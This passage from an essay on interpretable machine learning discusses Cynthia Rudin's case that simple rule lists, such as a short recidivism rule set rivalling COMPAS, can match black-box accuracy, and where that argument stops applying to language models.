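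She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A learning algorithm found a list of rules with similar accuracy, which predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
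- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Anyone can apply this list by hand and see when a clerk's typing error has changed the result. They can also object to its use of sex and age, which is harder when the formula is secret. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for noisy data with a few meaningful columns, but it isn't guaranteed for all data.

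The Twitter study supports Rudin on this kind of problem, since machines with one or two states predicted most users' behaviour about as well as a network did. Here the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use the network. She similarly proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Readable models still need testing with the people who will use them, because participants in the apartment experiments overlooked a clear formula's mistakes.

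No readable model today can write a program or answer arbitrary questions as well as current language models do. Even the weight-sparse transformers described earlier are far from that level. For open-ended language, the practical choice is therefore between using a network with incomplete audits and not using one, and a rule against unreadable models would require the second.

The reply applies to fewer cases than people often claim. Approving loans is a narrow task, even when a bank uses a language model that can do many others. The bank could use the model to extract income and debts from the documents, have a person check those figures, and then use a short list of rules to make the decision. The extraction step would still be unreadable, but its errors would be wrong numbers that an applicant can see and correct. This doesn't work where the judgment can't be reduced to a few checkable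 quantities, as in much medical or legal advice.
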